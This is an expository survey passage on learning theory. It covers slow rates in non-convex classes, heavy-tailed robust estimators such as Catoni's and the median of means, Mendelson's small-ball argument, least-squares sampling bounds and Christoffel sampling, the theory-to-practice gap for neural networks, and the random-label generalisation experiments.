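In a non-convex class, two predictors can have nearly equal losses and still be far apart. Let F contain only the constants 0 and 1, and let Y be 1 with probability 0.505 and 0 otherwise. The constant 1 has population loss 0.495 and the constant 0 has 0.505. In a sample of 10,000, the number of ones has mean 5,050 and standard deviation 50. It falls below 5,000 with probability of about 16 per cent, and training then picks the constant 0, which has an excess loss of 0.01. The two predictors disagree by 1 at every input, so their losses on each example differ by 1 even though their population losses are close. With 40,000 examples and a probability of 0.5025, training makes the wrong choice equally often and the excess loss is 0.005. The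 worst-case excess loss over distributions therefore falls only as 1/√n.

Adding all the constants between 0 and 1 makes the class convex. Training on the 10,000 examples then returns the sample mean, whose expected excess loss is 0.000025. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson proved in 1998 that if the closure of a class is not convex, no rule that must return a member of the class can avoid the slow rate in the worst case.

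### Noise at rare inputs

A rate of 1/n for the squared distance from m corresponds to 1/√n for the distance itself. Li and colleagues report that minimising the squared loss can fail to improve on this rate when the outputs contain little noise. Even when F contains m, the mean absolute distance from m can be of order 1/√n in problems where other methods achieve 1/n.

For example, suppose that one input in 10,000 is of a rare kind. The output is always 0.5 at common inputs, and 0 or 1 with equal probability at rare ones, so m is 0.5 everywhere. A competitor g predicts 0.504 at common inputs and 1 at rare ones. On 10,000 examples, g's small errors at common inputs raise its total squared error by 0.16 relative to m's. A single rare example with output 1 lowers it by 0.25, because g predicts the output exactly and m misses it by 0.5. Training picks g about 24 per cent of the time, although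 any common example is enough to show that g is wrong.

Li and colleagues analyse a different training rule, which Baraud and Maillard introduced in 2025. It gives each predictor f the score

max over h in F of (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) sign(h(Xᵢ) − f(Xᵢ))

and returns the predictor with the lowest score. A high score means that the outputs tend to lie on the same side of f as some rival h. In the example, g scores at least about 0.004, because the outputs at common inputs all lie below it. On a sample with one rare example of output 1, m scores only 0.00005, so the rule picks m.

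If the class F contains m, the error bound of Li and colleagues shrinks with the average noise variance. If F does not contain m, their rule's mean absolute distance from m is at most three times the smallest such distance in F, plus a term that vanishes as n grows. They also prove that no rule that returns a member of the class can guarantee a factor below three for every class and distribution. These results assume that outputs lie in [0, 1]. Baraud and Maillard allow heavy-tailed noise, but they fix the inputs in advance and measure the error only at those inputs.

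### Averages of heavy-tailed losses

Without a limit on the range, Chebyshev's inequality is nearly the best possible for a plain average. Catoni (2011), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, shows this with a distribution that takes the values −nη and nη with probability v/(2n²η²) each, and 0 otherwise, where η is the target error. Its mean is 0 and its variance is v.

When v = 1, n = 1,000 and η = 1, the outer values are ±1,000, and each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being one of them. A sample of 1,000 contains such a value with probability just under 0.001, and its average is then 1 or −1. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of an error this large by 0.001, so the bound can hardly be improved. The same is true for nonnegative losses such as the squared error. If the loss is 1,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, the population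 loss is 0.001, the variance is about 1, and the training loss is at least 1 with probability just under 0.001.

This distribution changes with n. For a fixed distribution with finite variance, the problem disappears as the sample grows, and Catoni suggests that this is why statisticians had overlooked it. If the fourth moment is also finite, his bounds for the average are close to those for normal data down to a failure probability of about 1/n, and get worse below that. For a squared error, the fourth moment of the loss is the eighth moment of the residual.

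Very small failure probabilities matter when training chooses among many predictors. In Catoni's example, choosing 10 input variables out of 100 gives 1.7 × 10¹³ candidate models. For the error bounds to hold for all the estimated losses at once with 95 per cent confidence, the union bound requires a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each. With v = 1 and 1,000 test examples, Chebyshev's inequality then guarantees only that each error is below about 590,000.

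### Catoni's estimator

Catoni replaces the average by the number θ that solves

Σᵢ ψ(α(Zᵢ − θ)) = 0,

where ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, ψ(−x) = −ψ(x), and α is a positive constant. With ψ(x) = x the solution would be the ordinary average. Catoni's function is very close to x when x is small, but it grows only logarithmically, so a single huge observation has limited influence.

This choice of ψ allows an exponential bound without light tails. Since e^ψ(x) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2 for every x,

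E[e^ψ(α(Z − θ))] ≤ 1 + α(μ − θ) + (α²/2)(v + (μ − θ)²),

where μ is the mean of Z. The right-hand side involves only the mean and the variance, whereas the mean of e^(αZ) may be infinite. Applying Markov's inequality to the product over the n examples, on each side of μ, and choosing the best α gives an error of at most

√(2v ln(2/δ)/(n − 2 ln(2/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For v = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001 this is 0.12, compared with 1.0 for the plain average. If the sample from the three-point distribution contains a value of 1,000, the estimate is about 0.07. For the 1.7 × 10¹³ models, the limit on every error is 0.27 instead of 590,000.

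Catoni also shows that little improvement is possible. No estimator can beat the plain average for all normal distributions with a given variance, and for normal data with v = 1 the plain average already has an error of 0.10 at this failure probability.

The constant α depends on v and δ. If v is unknown, Catoni can adapt the estimator to it, but computing a confidence interval from the data requires a further assumption, such as a bound on the fourth moment. In his simulations the ordinary sample variance worked well in place of v, though he has no proof for that version. One simulation drew samples of 100 values from a mixture in which a tenth of the values had a standard deviation of 30 and the rest had a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 repetitions, Catoni's estimator had smaller errors than the average at every probability level. With samples of 1,000, their errors were close.

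### The median of block averages

A simpler estimator, the median of means, dates from the 1980s. It divides the n examples into k blocks of equal size, averages the losses in each block, and takes the median of the k averages. Its guarantee follows from Chebyshev's inequality. Each block average has variance vk/n, so it lies within 2√(vk/n) of the mean with probability at least 3/4.

The median can be further away than that only if at least half the blocks are. The blocks are independent and each fails with probability at most 1/4, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that half of them fail by e^(−k/8). Setting k = 8 ln(1/δ) gives an error of at most

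√(32v ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, ignoring the rounding of k. Chebyshev's inequality is strong enough here because each block needs only a modest guarantee, and taking the median makes the overall failure probability exponentially small. On the bad three-point sample, one block has a large average and the median is 0.

The table gives the limits on the error for v = 1 and n = 1,000.

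| Failure probability | Average, Chebyshev | Median of means | Catoni | Average, normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.086 | 0.062 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| One in a million | 32 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

At a failure probability of 0.05, the median of means has a worse guarantee than the plain average, partly because the bound on the number of failed blocks is loose. An exact binomial calculation shows that 40 blocks of 25 samples keep the error within 0.40 with a failure probability of 0.0006.

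### Training on robust estimates

A learner can train on robust estimates by computing the median of means, or Catoni's estimate, of each predictor's loss and choosing the predictor with the lowest value. If every estimate is within ε of the population loss, the excess loss is at most 2ε, as before. With these estimates, the union bound makes ε depend on the number of predictors only through its logarithm, even if the losses are assumed only to have finite variance. But ε still falls only as 1/√n.

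Applying the median of means to differences between losses restores the fast rate. Suppose that F contains M predictors with values in [0, 1], including m, and that the noise has variance at most σ² at every input but may otherwise have any distribution. The difference between the squared errors of f and m is

(f(X) − m(X))² − 2(Y − m(X))(f(X) − m(X)).

Its mean is r² and its variance is at most (1 + 4σ²)r², where r = ‖f − m‖. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the median of means is within c·r of r² for every f in F, where c² = 32(1 + 4σ²) ln(M/δ)/n.

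The procedure then scores each f by its largest estimated disadvantage against any rival g in F, and returns the f with the lowest score. The score of m is at most the maximum of c·r − r², which is c²/4. The chosen predictor scores no higher, so its distance r from m satisfies r² − c·r ≤ c²/4. Its excess loss is therefore at most 1.46c², or about 47(1 + 4σ²) ln(M/δ)/n. For a million predictors, σ² = 1/4, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000, the limit is 0.016. This is about five times the limit of 0.0033 for outputs in [0, 1], but it allows outputs of any size. Lugosi and Mendelson developed pairwise comparisons of this kind into a general method, published in 2019.

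Robust training is harder than minimising the ordinary training loss, because the median of block averages is not a convex function of the coefficients, even for linear predictors. It can also discard errors that matter. In the house-price example, only about 2.5 per cent of 25-house blocks contain a mansion, so the median of 40 block averages is almost always 1, while the population loss is about 11. The guarantee still holds, because v is about 100,000 and the permitted error is 126, but training on this estimate would do almost nothing to correct the predictor's errors on mansions.

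### Learning without concentration

Ordinary training on the plain average can also reach fast rates with heavy-tailed data, as Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration*, showed for convex classes. Write h = f − f_F for the deviation of a predictor from the best one and ξ = Y − f_F(X) for the residual of the best predictor. Then

L_n(f) − L_n(f_F) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(Xᵢ)² − (2/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ h(Xᵢ).

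This difference is never positive for f̂, so any f for which it is positive cannot be the learned predictor. In a companion paper, *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014), Mendelson gives a version with simple constants. Suppose that on some sample, every f in F with ‖h‖ ≥ r satisfies two conditions:

- (1/n) Σᵢ h(Xᵢ)² is at least ½‖h‖²;
- (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ h(Xᵢ) is within less than ¼‖h‖² of its mean.

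Because F is convex, the mean of ξh is at most zero. The difference in training loss is then greater than ½‖h‖² − 2 · ¼‖h‖² = 0 for every such f, so f̂ lies within r of f_F.

The first condition only bounds the average of h(Xᵢ)² from below, so a few enormous values can only make it easier to satisfy, though they would break an upper bound. Mendelson illustrates the difference with a variable Z for which |Z| = 2√n with probability 1/n² and |Z| = 1 otherwise. For n = 1,000, the large value is about 63, its probability is one in a million, and the mean of Z² is 1.004. The sample contains a large value with probability about 0.001, and the average of Z² is then about 5 or more, so no two-sided bound can have an exponentially small failure probability. But the average is never below 1, which is more than 99 per cent of the mean.

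For other variables, Mendelson assumes that h is not too concentrated near zero: for some positive constants u and q, every difference h between two members of F satisfies

P(|h(X)| ≥ u‖h‖) ≥ q.

This is the small-ball condition. For a single h, the number of examples with |h(Xᵢ)| ≥ u‖h‖ is binomial with mean at least qn. By Hoeffding's inequality, this number is at least qn/2 except with probability at most e^(−nq²/2), and the average of h(Xᵢ)² is then at least (q/2)u²‖h‖². The constant (q/2)u² is smaller than ½, but the argument still works if we tighten the second condition to match.

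A mild moment condition guarantees this. If E[h⁴] is at most κ(E[h²])², the Paley–Zygmund inequality gives q = 9/(16κ) for u = 1/2. With κ = 3, q is about 0.19, and for n = 1,000 the failure probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Despite his paper's title, Mendelson uses concentration bounds to extend this to all of F at once. He applies them to the fraction of examples on which |h| is large, which lies between 0 and 1 even if h is unbounded. He smooths the threshold so that Rademacher complexity can bound the fluctuations. It is enough to consider deviations with ‖h‖ = r. If f is further away, F also contains a predictor at distance r in the same direction because F is convex, and scaling h multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same factor.

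### Two sources of error

Mendelson's bound on ‖f̂ − f_F‖ is twice the larger of two radii, one for each condition. The first depends on F and the inputs but not on the noise, and it limits how far apart two predictors can be if they agree on every training input. Even noiseless training data can't distinguish such predictors. Mendelson cites a proof that, for every training rule, there is a target in the class for which the error is at least a quarter of the largest distance between such predictors, with probability at least one half. The second radius measures how strongly the deviations can correlate with the actual residuals ξ.

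Earlier bounds for bounded classes used one radius, based on correlation with coin flips, so they did not improve when the noise was small. Mendelson compares the two approaches on linear prediction from d inputs that are independent random signs. The absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most R, the best predictor is linear, and the noise is independent of the inputs with standard deviation σ. For large samples, the older bound on the squared distance is of order R²d/n, and the new one is of order σ²d/n. For R = 10, σ = 0.1, d = 100 and n = 100,000, the bounds are 0.1 and 0.00001, ignoring constants. If σ = 0 and n exceeds a constant multiple of d, the new bound is zero and training recovers the coefficients exactly. The independence of the noise matters because, in the example with rare inputs, the noise was small on average but occurred where the predictors differed most.

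The theorem's constants are far too large to use for choosing a sample size. For linear predictors with normally distributed inputs, the first condition as stated requires about 8,900 examples per coefficient, even with the best choice of u.

The small-ball condition does not help with the second source of error. For linear predictors with uncorrelated inputs of mean zero and variance 1, and independent noise of variance σ², Markov's inequality gives

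excess loss ≤ 16dσ²/(nδ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the first condition holds with the constant ½. This has the fast rate in n and requires only a finite noise variance, but it grows as 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ).

When training minimizes the plain average, the excess loss can actually depend on δ in this way. Suppose F consists of all constant functions. Training then returns the sample mean of the outputs. Every h is constant, so the average of h² is exactly ‖h‖², and the excess loss comes entirely from the noise and equals the squared error of the sample mean. If the outputs follow Catoni's three-point distribution with v = 1 and n = 1,000, the expected excess loss is 0.001, but with probability just under 0.001 it is 1 or more. Predicting Catoni's estimate instead of the sample mean keeps the excess loss below 0.016 with probability at least 0.999.

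## Least squares on randomly sampled points (2011–2026)

Mendelson's analysis separates the error due to noise from the error due to predictors that agree on every training input but differ elsewhere. Some problems in scientific computing have only the second kind of error. For example, an engineer might run a slow simulation at n random settings and fit a faster formula to its exact outputs. If the formula is a sum of fixed functions with adjustable coefficients, a single matrix determines whether the sample is good enough.

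Suppose Y = g(X) without noise, and let F be an m-dimensional linear space of functions, such as the polynomials of degree below m. (The regression function, earlier written m, is now g.) The population loss of f is ‖g − f‖². The best predictor in F, f_F, leaves a residual ξ = g − f_F, so the approximation error is ‖ξ‖².

### The Gram matrix

Choose a basis φ₁, …, φ_m of F that is orthonormal, which means that E[φ_j(X)φ_k(X)] is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. The Gram matrix G contains the sample versions of these means:

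G_jk = (1/n) Σᵢ φ_j(Xᵢ)φ_k(Xᵢ).

Each entry is an average over the sample, and the mean of G is the identity matrix I. A function f = Σ a_jφ_j has squared norm ‖f‖² = |a|², and its sample version, ‖f‖ₙ² = (1/n) Σᵢ f(Xᵢ)², equals aᵀGa. The two differ by aᵀ(G − I)a, whose largest absolute value over vectors a of length 1 is the spectral norm ‖G − I‖. The condition ‖G − I‖ ≤ 1/2 is therefore the same as

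½‖f‖² ≤ ‖f‖ₙ² ≤ (3/2)‖f‖² for every f in F.

This is uniform convergence with a relative error, over a class that is infinite and unbounded.

If g belongs to F, the fit is now exact. The difference f̂ − g lies in F and is zero at every sampled point, so its norm is zero. If g lies outside F, then f̂ − f_F is the least-squares fit to the residual ξ. Its coefficients a solve Ga = b, where b_k = (1/n) Σᵢ ξ(Xᵢ)φ_k(Xᵢ). Since ξ is orthogonal to F, each b_k has mean zero and variance E[ξ²φ_k²]/n. Let

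S(x) = φ₁(x)² + … + φ_m(x)²,

and let K be its largest value. Adding up the variances gives E|b|² = E[ξ²S]/n ≤ K‖ξ‖²/n. When ‖G − I‖ ≤ 1/2, every eigenvalue of G is at least 1/2, so |a| ≤ 2|b|. The excess loss is |a|², and its mean over the samples that meet the condition, counting the others as zero, is at most

(4K/n)‖ξ‖².

With K = 50 and n = 4,300, this is less than 5 per cent of the approximation error.

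The norms are equivalent only inside F. If g has a narrow spike that the sample misses, the training loss can be close to zero while the population loss is large. The spike is then part of ξ, so the fit is still close to the best function in F, but the training loss doesn't show that this function approximates g poorly.

### Two bounds on the same matrix

A Chebyshev-type argument bounds the probability of a bad sample. The sum of the squared entries of G − I, known as the squared Frobenius norm, is never less than ‖G − I‖². Its mean is the sum of the variances of the entries:

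(1/n)(E[S²] − m) ≤ (1/n)(Km − m) = m(K − 1)/n.

The inequality holds because S never exceeds K and has mean m. Markov's inequality then gives

P(‖G − I‖ ≥ 1/2) ≤ 4m(K − 1)/n.

For m = K = 50 and a failure probability of 0.01, this requires 980,000 points to determine 50 coefficients.

An exponential does much better than a square, as it did for a million predictors. G is a sum of n independent matrices, one for each point, with eigenvalues between 0 and K/n. If G has an eigenvalue of at least 3/2, then the trace of e^(sG) is at least e^(3s/2) for any s > 0, so Markov's inequality bounds the probability by e^(−3s/2) E[tr e^(sG)]. The exponential of a sum of matrices is generally not the product of their exponentials, but the Golden–Thompson inequality, tr e^(A+B) ≤ tr(e^A e^B), allows the proof to treat one point at a time. Each point multiplies the bound on the mean trace by at most 1 + (e^(sK/n)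 − 1)/K. The trace of I is m, so the result after n points is at most

m exp(n(e^(sK/n) − 1)/K).

Setting s = (n/K) ln(3/2) bounds the probability of such an eigenvalue by m e^(−0.108n/K). Eigenvalues below 1/2 are less likely still, which gives the matrix Chernoff bound:

P(‖G − I‖ > 1/2) ≤ 2m e^(−0.108n/K).

Rudolf Ahlswede and Andreas Winter introduced this method in a 2002 paper on quantum channels. The method requires n of order K log m, which is about 4,300 points in the example above. For a failure probability of one in a million, the requirement rises to 8,500 points, while the Chebyshev-type bound requires 9.8 billion.

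The accuracy of the fit depends only on the lower half of the norm equivalence, as in the small-ball argument. Adcock's *Optimal sampling for least-squares approximation* (2025) gives a one-sided version of the bound, which reduces 4,300 to about 2,800. The upper half keeps the linear equations well conditioned, which limits the effect of rounding errors.

A simple example can be used to compare the matrix bound with the number of points actually needed. Let F be the space of functions that are constant on each of 50 equally probable cells of the input space. Then K = m = 50 and G is diagonal, with each diagonal entry equal to the number of points in a cell divided by n/50. The condition ‖G − I‖ ≤ 1/2 means that every count is within 50 per cent of its mean. A direct calculation with the binomial distribution shows that this requires about 2,900 points for a failure probability of 0.01.

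### From a good matrix to a good fit

Cohen, Davenport and Leviatan (2018), in *On the stability and accuracy of least squares approximations*, a corrected version of a paper from 2011, combined these steps into a theorem. Suppose that |g| never exceeds M, and cut off any predictions of f̂ outside [−M, M]. Choose a number r > 0 and suppose that

K ≤ κn/ln n, where κ = 0.108/(1 + r).

Then the expected population loss is at most

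(1 + 4κ/ln n)‖ξ‖² + 8M²/n^r.

The first term comes from samples with a good Gram matrix. The last term covers the bad samples, which have probability at most 2/n^r. The cut-off is necessary because the fit could be arbitrarily large on these bad samples. For n = 10,000 and r = 1, the theorem applies for K up to 58, and the expected loss is then at most 2.4 per cent above the best possible, plus 0.0008M².

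Older bounds for the same procedure included a term of order M²m ln n/n even for data without noise, so they could not guarantee a loss below order 1/n. In the theorem, the loss can fall as fast as the approximation error. If g has four continuous derivatives and F consists of polynomials on an interval with uniformly distributed inputs, Cohen and colleagues obtain a rate of n⁻⁴, up to logarithms. Noise of variance σ² adds a term 8σ²m/n, which is of the same order as the excess loss in linear regression, and slows the rate to n^(−4/5).

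### Polynomials and the ends of the interval

K depends on the space and the input distribution. It is at least m, because S has mean m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, S(x) is also the largest value of f(x)² among functions in F with ‖f‖ = 1, so K is large when one of these functions has a tall, narrow peak that a random sample can miss.

For polynomials on [−1, 1] with uniform inputs, the orthonormal basis consists of scaled Legendre polynomials. The k-th of these has its largest square, 2k − 1, at the ends of the interval, and hence

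K = 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2m − 1) = m².

Away from the ends, S(x) is only of order m. If the inputs instead follow the Chebyshev density 1/(π√(1 − x²)), which is highest near the ends, K is 2m − 1. The table gives the number of points required when m = 50 and the failure probability is 0.01.

| Space and distribution of inputs | K | Chebyshev-type bound | Matrix Chernoff bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant on 50 equally likely cells | 50 | 980,000 | 4,300 |
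| Polynomials, Chebyshev density | 99 | 2 million | 8,400 |
| Polynomials, uniform density | 2,500 | 50 million | 213,000 |

Cohen and colleagues tested this on samples of 1/(1 + 25x²), a smooth function that Runge used to show that interpolation at evenly spaced points can fail. For each n up to 200, they found the polynomial degree with the smallest error, averaged over 50 samples. This degree grew roughly as 2.5√n for uniform points and 0.7n for Chebyshev points. With degrees close to n, the errors became very large for both distributions, even though the data contained no noise.

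Quadratic growth in the number of samples is necessary under uniform sampling. Adcock's survey reports a proof that if n grows more slowly than m², the least-squares fit becomes exponentially unstable, as does any other method that is similarly accurate on exact data.

### Choosing where to sample

An engineer who chooses the simulation settings can sample more densely where S is large and give those points less weight. Draw the points from the original distribution multiplied by S(x)/m, and give a point at x the weight m/S(x) in the sum of squares. The weights cancel the change of distribution, so the weighted Gram matrix still has mean I. Each point now contributes a matrix with largest eigenvalue

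(1/n) · (m/S(x)) · S(x) = m/n.

The constant K is now m, its lowest possible value, so n of order m log m is enough for any linear space. For the 50-dimensional space of polynomials, the number of points required falls from 213,000 to 4,300, with the error still measured under the uniform distribution. Approximation theorists call 1/S the Christoffel function and this method Christoffel sampling. Hampton and Doostan proposed it for polynomials, and Cohen and Migliorati extended it to general spaces.

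The weights can be very large where S is small, which magnifies errors in the data there. Adcock's survey recommends drawing the points from an equal mixture of the original and new distributions. This keeps every weight below 2 and at most doubles the number of points needed.

The method needs an orthonormal basis to compute S. On an irregular domain, there may be no formula for one, so the functions are usually orthogonalised over a random grid, which takes on the order of K log m points. *Refinement-Based Christoffel Sampling for Least Squares Approximation in Non-Orthogonal Bases* (Herremans and Adcock, 2025) introduces a procedure that avoids this large grid. It starts with a constant upper bound on S, draws a modest number of points from the density defined by that bound, and uses them to lower the bound. Each round reduces the bound's mean by a constant factor until it is close to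 m, so the amount of computation grows only logarithmically with K.

A method that uses fewer points can still take more computing time. For polynomials, Christoffel sampling puts many points near the ends of the interval, where a simulation may be slowest. If a run at x takes time proportional to 1/(1 − x²), the expected time is infinite. Adcock (2025), in *Function recovery and optimal sampling in the presence of nonuniform evaluation costs*, proposes sampling away from the ends and extrapolating the polynomial to them. The expected time is then of order m² log m, which he shows is close to the best possible.

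In most machine learning, the inputs come from an unknown distribution that nobody can choose, so K is unknown too, and it can be arbitrarily large. Cohen and colleagues give the example of straight lines on [−1, 1] when all inputs lie within ε of zero. The slope function must be very steep to have norm 1, which makes K of order 1/ε².

### Removing the logarithm

In general, the number of independent points needed is at least of order m log m. In the example with 50 cells, G is singular if any cell is empty, and it takes about 420 independent points to fill every cell with probability 0.99. If the points were chosen by hand, 50 would be enough, one in each cell, and the two norms would be equal on all of F. Cohen and colleagues show that evenly spaced points also make the two norms equal for trigonometric polynomials.

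For an arbitrary linear space, good points are harder to find. One approach draws order m log m points and then discards most of them. The proof of the Kadison–Singer conjecture, a problem from operator theory, led to theorems showing that some subset of order m points is enough, but searching for it took exponential time. Adcock's survey describes newer algorithms that run in polynomial time. One of them can use exactly m points, but its error factor then grows as a power of m.

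Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, survey the same subject from a worst-case point of view. They fix a class of possible functions g and study the smallest error that any method can guarantee from n sampled values. They report that, for many classical classes, practical sampling methods do only slightly worse than the best linear approximation, which requires complete knowledge of g. They also give bounds in terms of nonlinear approximation, but some of these have no explicit algorithm.

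### Beyond linear spaces

The Gram matrix argument uses linearity when it places f̂ − f_F in the same space as the predictors. In some nonlinear classes, the differences lie in a manageable number of linear spaces. For example, let F contain all sums of at most 10 functions, with any coefficients, from a list of 10,000 orthonormal functions with values ±1. The difference between two such sums involves at most 20 functions, so it lies in one of about 4 × 10⁶¹ spaces of dimension 20. A union bound over these spaces, with the matrix Chernoff bound for each, requires about 28,000 points for a failure probability of 0.01. Fitting all 10,000 coefficients would require 1.3 million. (Adcock's survey gives general theorems of this type.)

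Neural networks have no such structure. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, and three of these units can produce a triangular spike of height 1 and any width. However many points the sample contains, a narrow enough spike fits between two of them. The network with this spike returns 0 at every sample point but not everywhere, so no finite sample makes the norms equivalent. The analogue of K, the largest value of f(x)²/‖f‖², is infinite.

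Networks form a linear space again if their hidden weights are fixed in advance and only the last layer is fitted. *Optimal Neural Network Approximation via Empirical Least Squares with Deterministic Samples* (2026) studies such networks on a sphere and uses polynomial approximation to compare the sampled and true norms of the error. For networks with trained hidden weights, Adcock suggests alternating between training and sampling, choosing each new batch of points for a linear space derived from the current network. He considers Christoffel sampling itself unsuitable for deep networks because their complexity far exceeds the number of samples.

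### The theory-to-practice gap

Neural networks can approximate many functions with surprisingly few weights, but *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) showed that correspondingly few samples are not, in general, enough to find the approximation. The paper considers the functions g on the d-dimensional unit cube such that, for every N, some ReLU network with at most N non-zero weights is within N^(−α) of g everywhere. (The definition also limits the depth of the network and the size of its weights.) If n samples could determine n weights, the error would fall as n^(−α). For polynomials, sampling does achieve the rate suggested by the number of coefficients.

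Grohs and Voigtlaender studied algorithms, including randomised ones, that use only sampled values. They proved that for networks with at least three layers, no such algorithm can guarantee a rate better than n^(−1/d) for the largest error over the cube, however large α is. In ten dimensions, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes on the order of 10¹⁰ samples. If the depth is unlimited, no such algorithm can guarantee a rate of n^(−c) for any c > 0.

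Faster rates are possible in the L2 norm. The best guaranteed rate lies between n^(−1/(2 + 2/α)) and n^(−3/2), and for unlimited depth it approaches n^(−1/2) as α grows, which corresponds to 1/n for the squared loss. Grohs and Voigtlaender also study how well the integral of g can be estimated. An ordinary Monte Carlo average has an error of order n^(−1/2) for this problem, and with unlimited depth no algorithm can guarantee a better rate than n⁻¹.

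These rates come from narrow bumps that the sample points miss. Any n points in the d-dimensional cube leave an empty region of width about n^(−1/d). A small network can represent a function that is zero except for a bump in that region, and an algorithm given only the sampled values, which are all zero, cannot distinguish this function from the zero function. If the slope of the bump is limited, its height is about n^(−1/d) and its L2 norm is about n^(−1/d − 1/2). Deeper networks can represent steeper bumps whose height need not shrink as n grows, and the L2 norm is then about n^(−1/2).

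Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner proved in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) that the exponent for the L2 norm can't exceed 1/2 + 1/d, whatever the depth. In 100 dimensions this limit is 0.51, compared with the earlier limit of 1.5. They extended the result to neural operators, which map functions to functions, such as the initial state of a fluid to a later one. For neural operators the exponent is at most 1/2, and for the largest error over a compact set of inputs, no convergence rate that is a power of n is possible.

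These are all worst cases over a very broad class, and a particular g may have structure that makes it easier to learn. The gap also matters less when the data are noisy, since noise limits even linear regression to an excess loss of order 1/n. It matters most for the engineer with exact simulations, who could hope for a rate of n⁻⁴ by fitting polynomials to a smooth g.

The difficulty remains even if g is itself a network of known size. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) found that guaranteeing a largest error of at most ε again takes on the order of ε^(−d) samples.

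### Smooth activations

A unit that computes the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) cannot produce a spike that is exactly zero elsewhere, because a network of such units that vanishes on an interval vanishes everywhere. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, used this to prove a form of norm equivalence. Take tanh networks with a fixed architecture and N parameters, and restrict the parameters to a closed and bounded set that excludes redundant units, such as two units in a layer with identical incoming weights and biases. Then for almost every choice of 2N + 1 points there is a constant γ > 0 such that, for any two networks u and v in the set,

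largest difference at the sampled points ≥ γ × largest difference anywhere in the domain.

The number 2N + 1 comes from counting dimensions. A pair of networks has 2N parameters, and each typical sample point lowers the dimension of the set of pairs of distinct networks that agree on the sample by at least one, so no such pair remains after 2N + 1 points. Fitting a continuous function g by minimising the largest error at these points then gives an error at most 1 + 2/γ times the best possible with these networks.

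The theorem gives no useful value for γ, which can be extremely small. For example, a network with one input and two hidden tanh units has seven parameters, so the theorem requires 15 points. Any 15 points in [0, 1] leave some location at least 0.03 away from all of them. With weights of 1,000, the two units can produce a smooth spike there with a half-width of about 0.005. Two networks whose spikes have heights 1 and 1/2 differ by 1/2 at the peak, but by only about 10⁻²² at the nearest sampled point. If the set contains both networks, γ is at most about 2 × 10⁻²², and ordinary computer arithmetic cannot detect the difference between them at the sampled points.

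Grohs and Trödler also prove that a form of gradient descent finds the right network from exact samples if it starts close enough to the correct parameters. In separate work from 2026, they study samples with rounded values. Under suitable assumptions, no algorithm can then guarantee an expected L2 error of smaller order than n^(−1/2) until n reaches a threshold that can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

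## Neural networks that fit their training data exactly (2016–2026)

The spikes that make sampling fail in the worst case need not appear in a network trained on real data. Networks with far more weights than training examples often reach zero training error, even on noisy data, and still predict new cases well. Most of the bounds described so far cannot explain this, and since 2016 theorists have disagreed about which tools can.

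### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same image classifiers on true labels and on random labels. Most of their experiments used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Random labels carry no information about new images, so a classifier trained on them does no better than random guessing, which has an error rate of about 90 per cent. The table gives results for networks trained without explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. With true labels, all four networks had zero training error.

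| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. As Zhang and colleagues randomised more of the labels, the training error stayed at zero and the test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95 per cent of the random labels without any adjustment to its training settings.

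The usual explanation for a small generalisation gap was that the class of predictors is simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment counts against this. A simple class would have a small gap on any labels. Random labels force the population error to be high, so the training error would also have to be high, but it was close to zero. Explicit regularisation does not explain the results either. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on the weights reduced Inception's test error from 14.3 to 11.0 per cent, so the network predicted well even without them.

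A network can fit arbitrary labels with relatively few weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network of rectified linear units with 2n + d weights can fit any outputs at n distinct inputs with d coordinates. The first layer projects the inputs onto a line along which no two coincide, and each of the n units switches on just before one of the projected points. One more unit is on at each successive point, so we can set that unit's output weight to match the point's output without changing the outputs at earlier points. For CIFAR10, cropped to 2,352 numbers per image, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

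### Bounds above 100 per cent

Vapnik and Chervonenkis bound the probability of a gap above ε by 4 m(2n) e^(−nε²/8), where m(2n) is the number of lists of right and wrong answers the networks can produce on 2n examples. When the task is to tell one class from the rest and n = 50,000, two-layer networks with about 202,000 weights can produce all 2^(100,000) lists, by the construction above. Even for ε = 1, the largest gap possible, the bound is then about e^(63,000), which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

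The later bound, K√(V/n), has the same problem, because V is at least on the order of the number of weights. Setting V = 1,735,178 for the network with three hidden layers gives √(V/n) = 5.9, but the error rate cannot exceed 1. Wu and Yang still describe VC bounds as "not necessarily informative" for deep learning.

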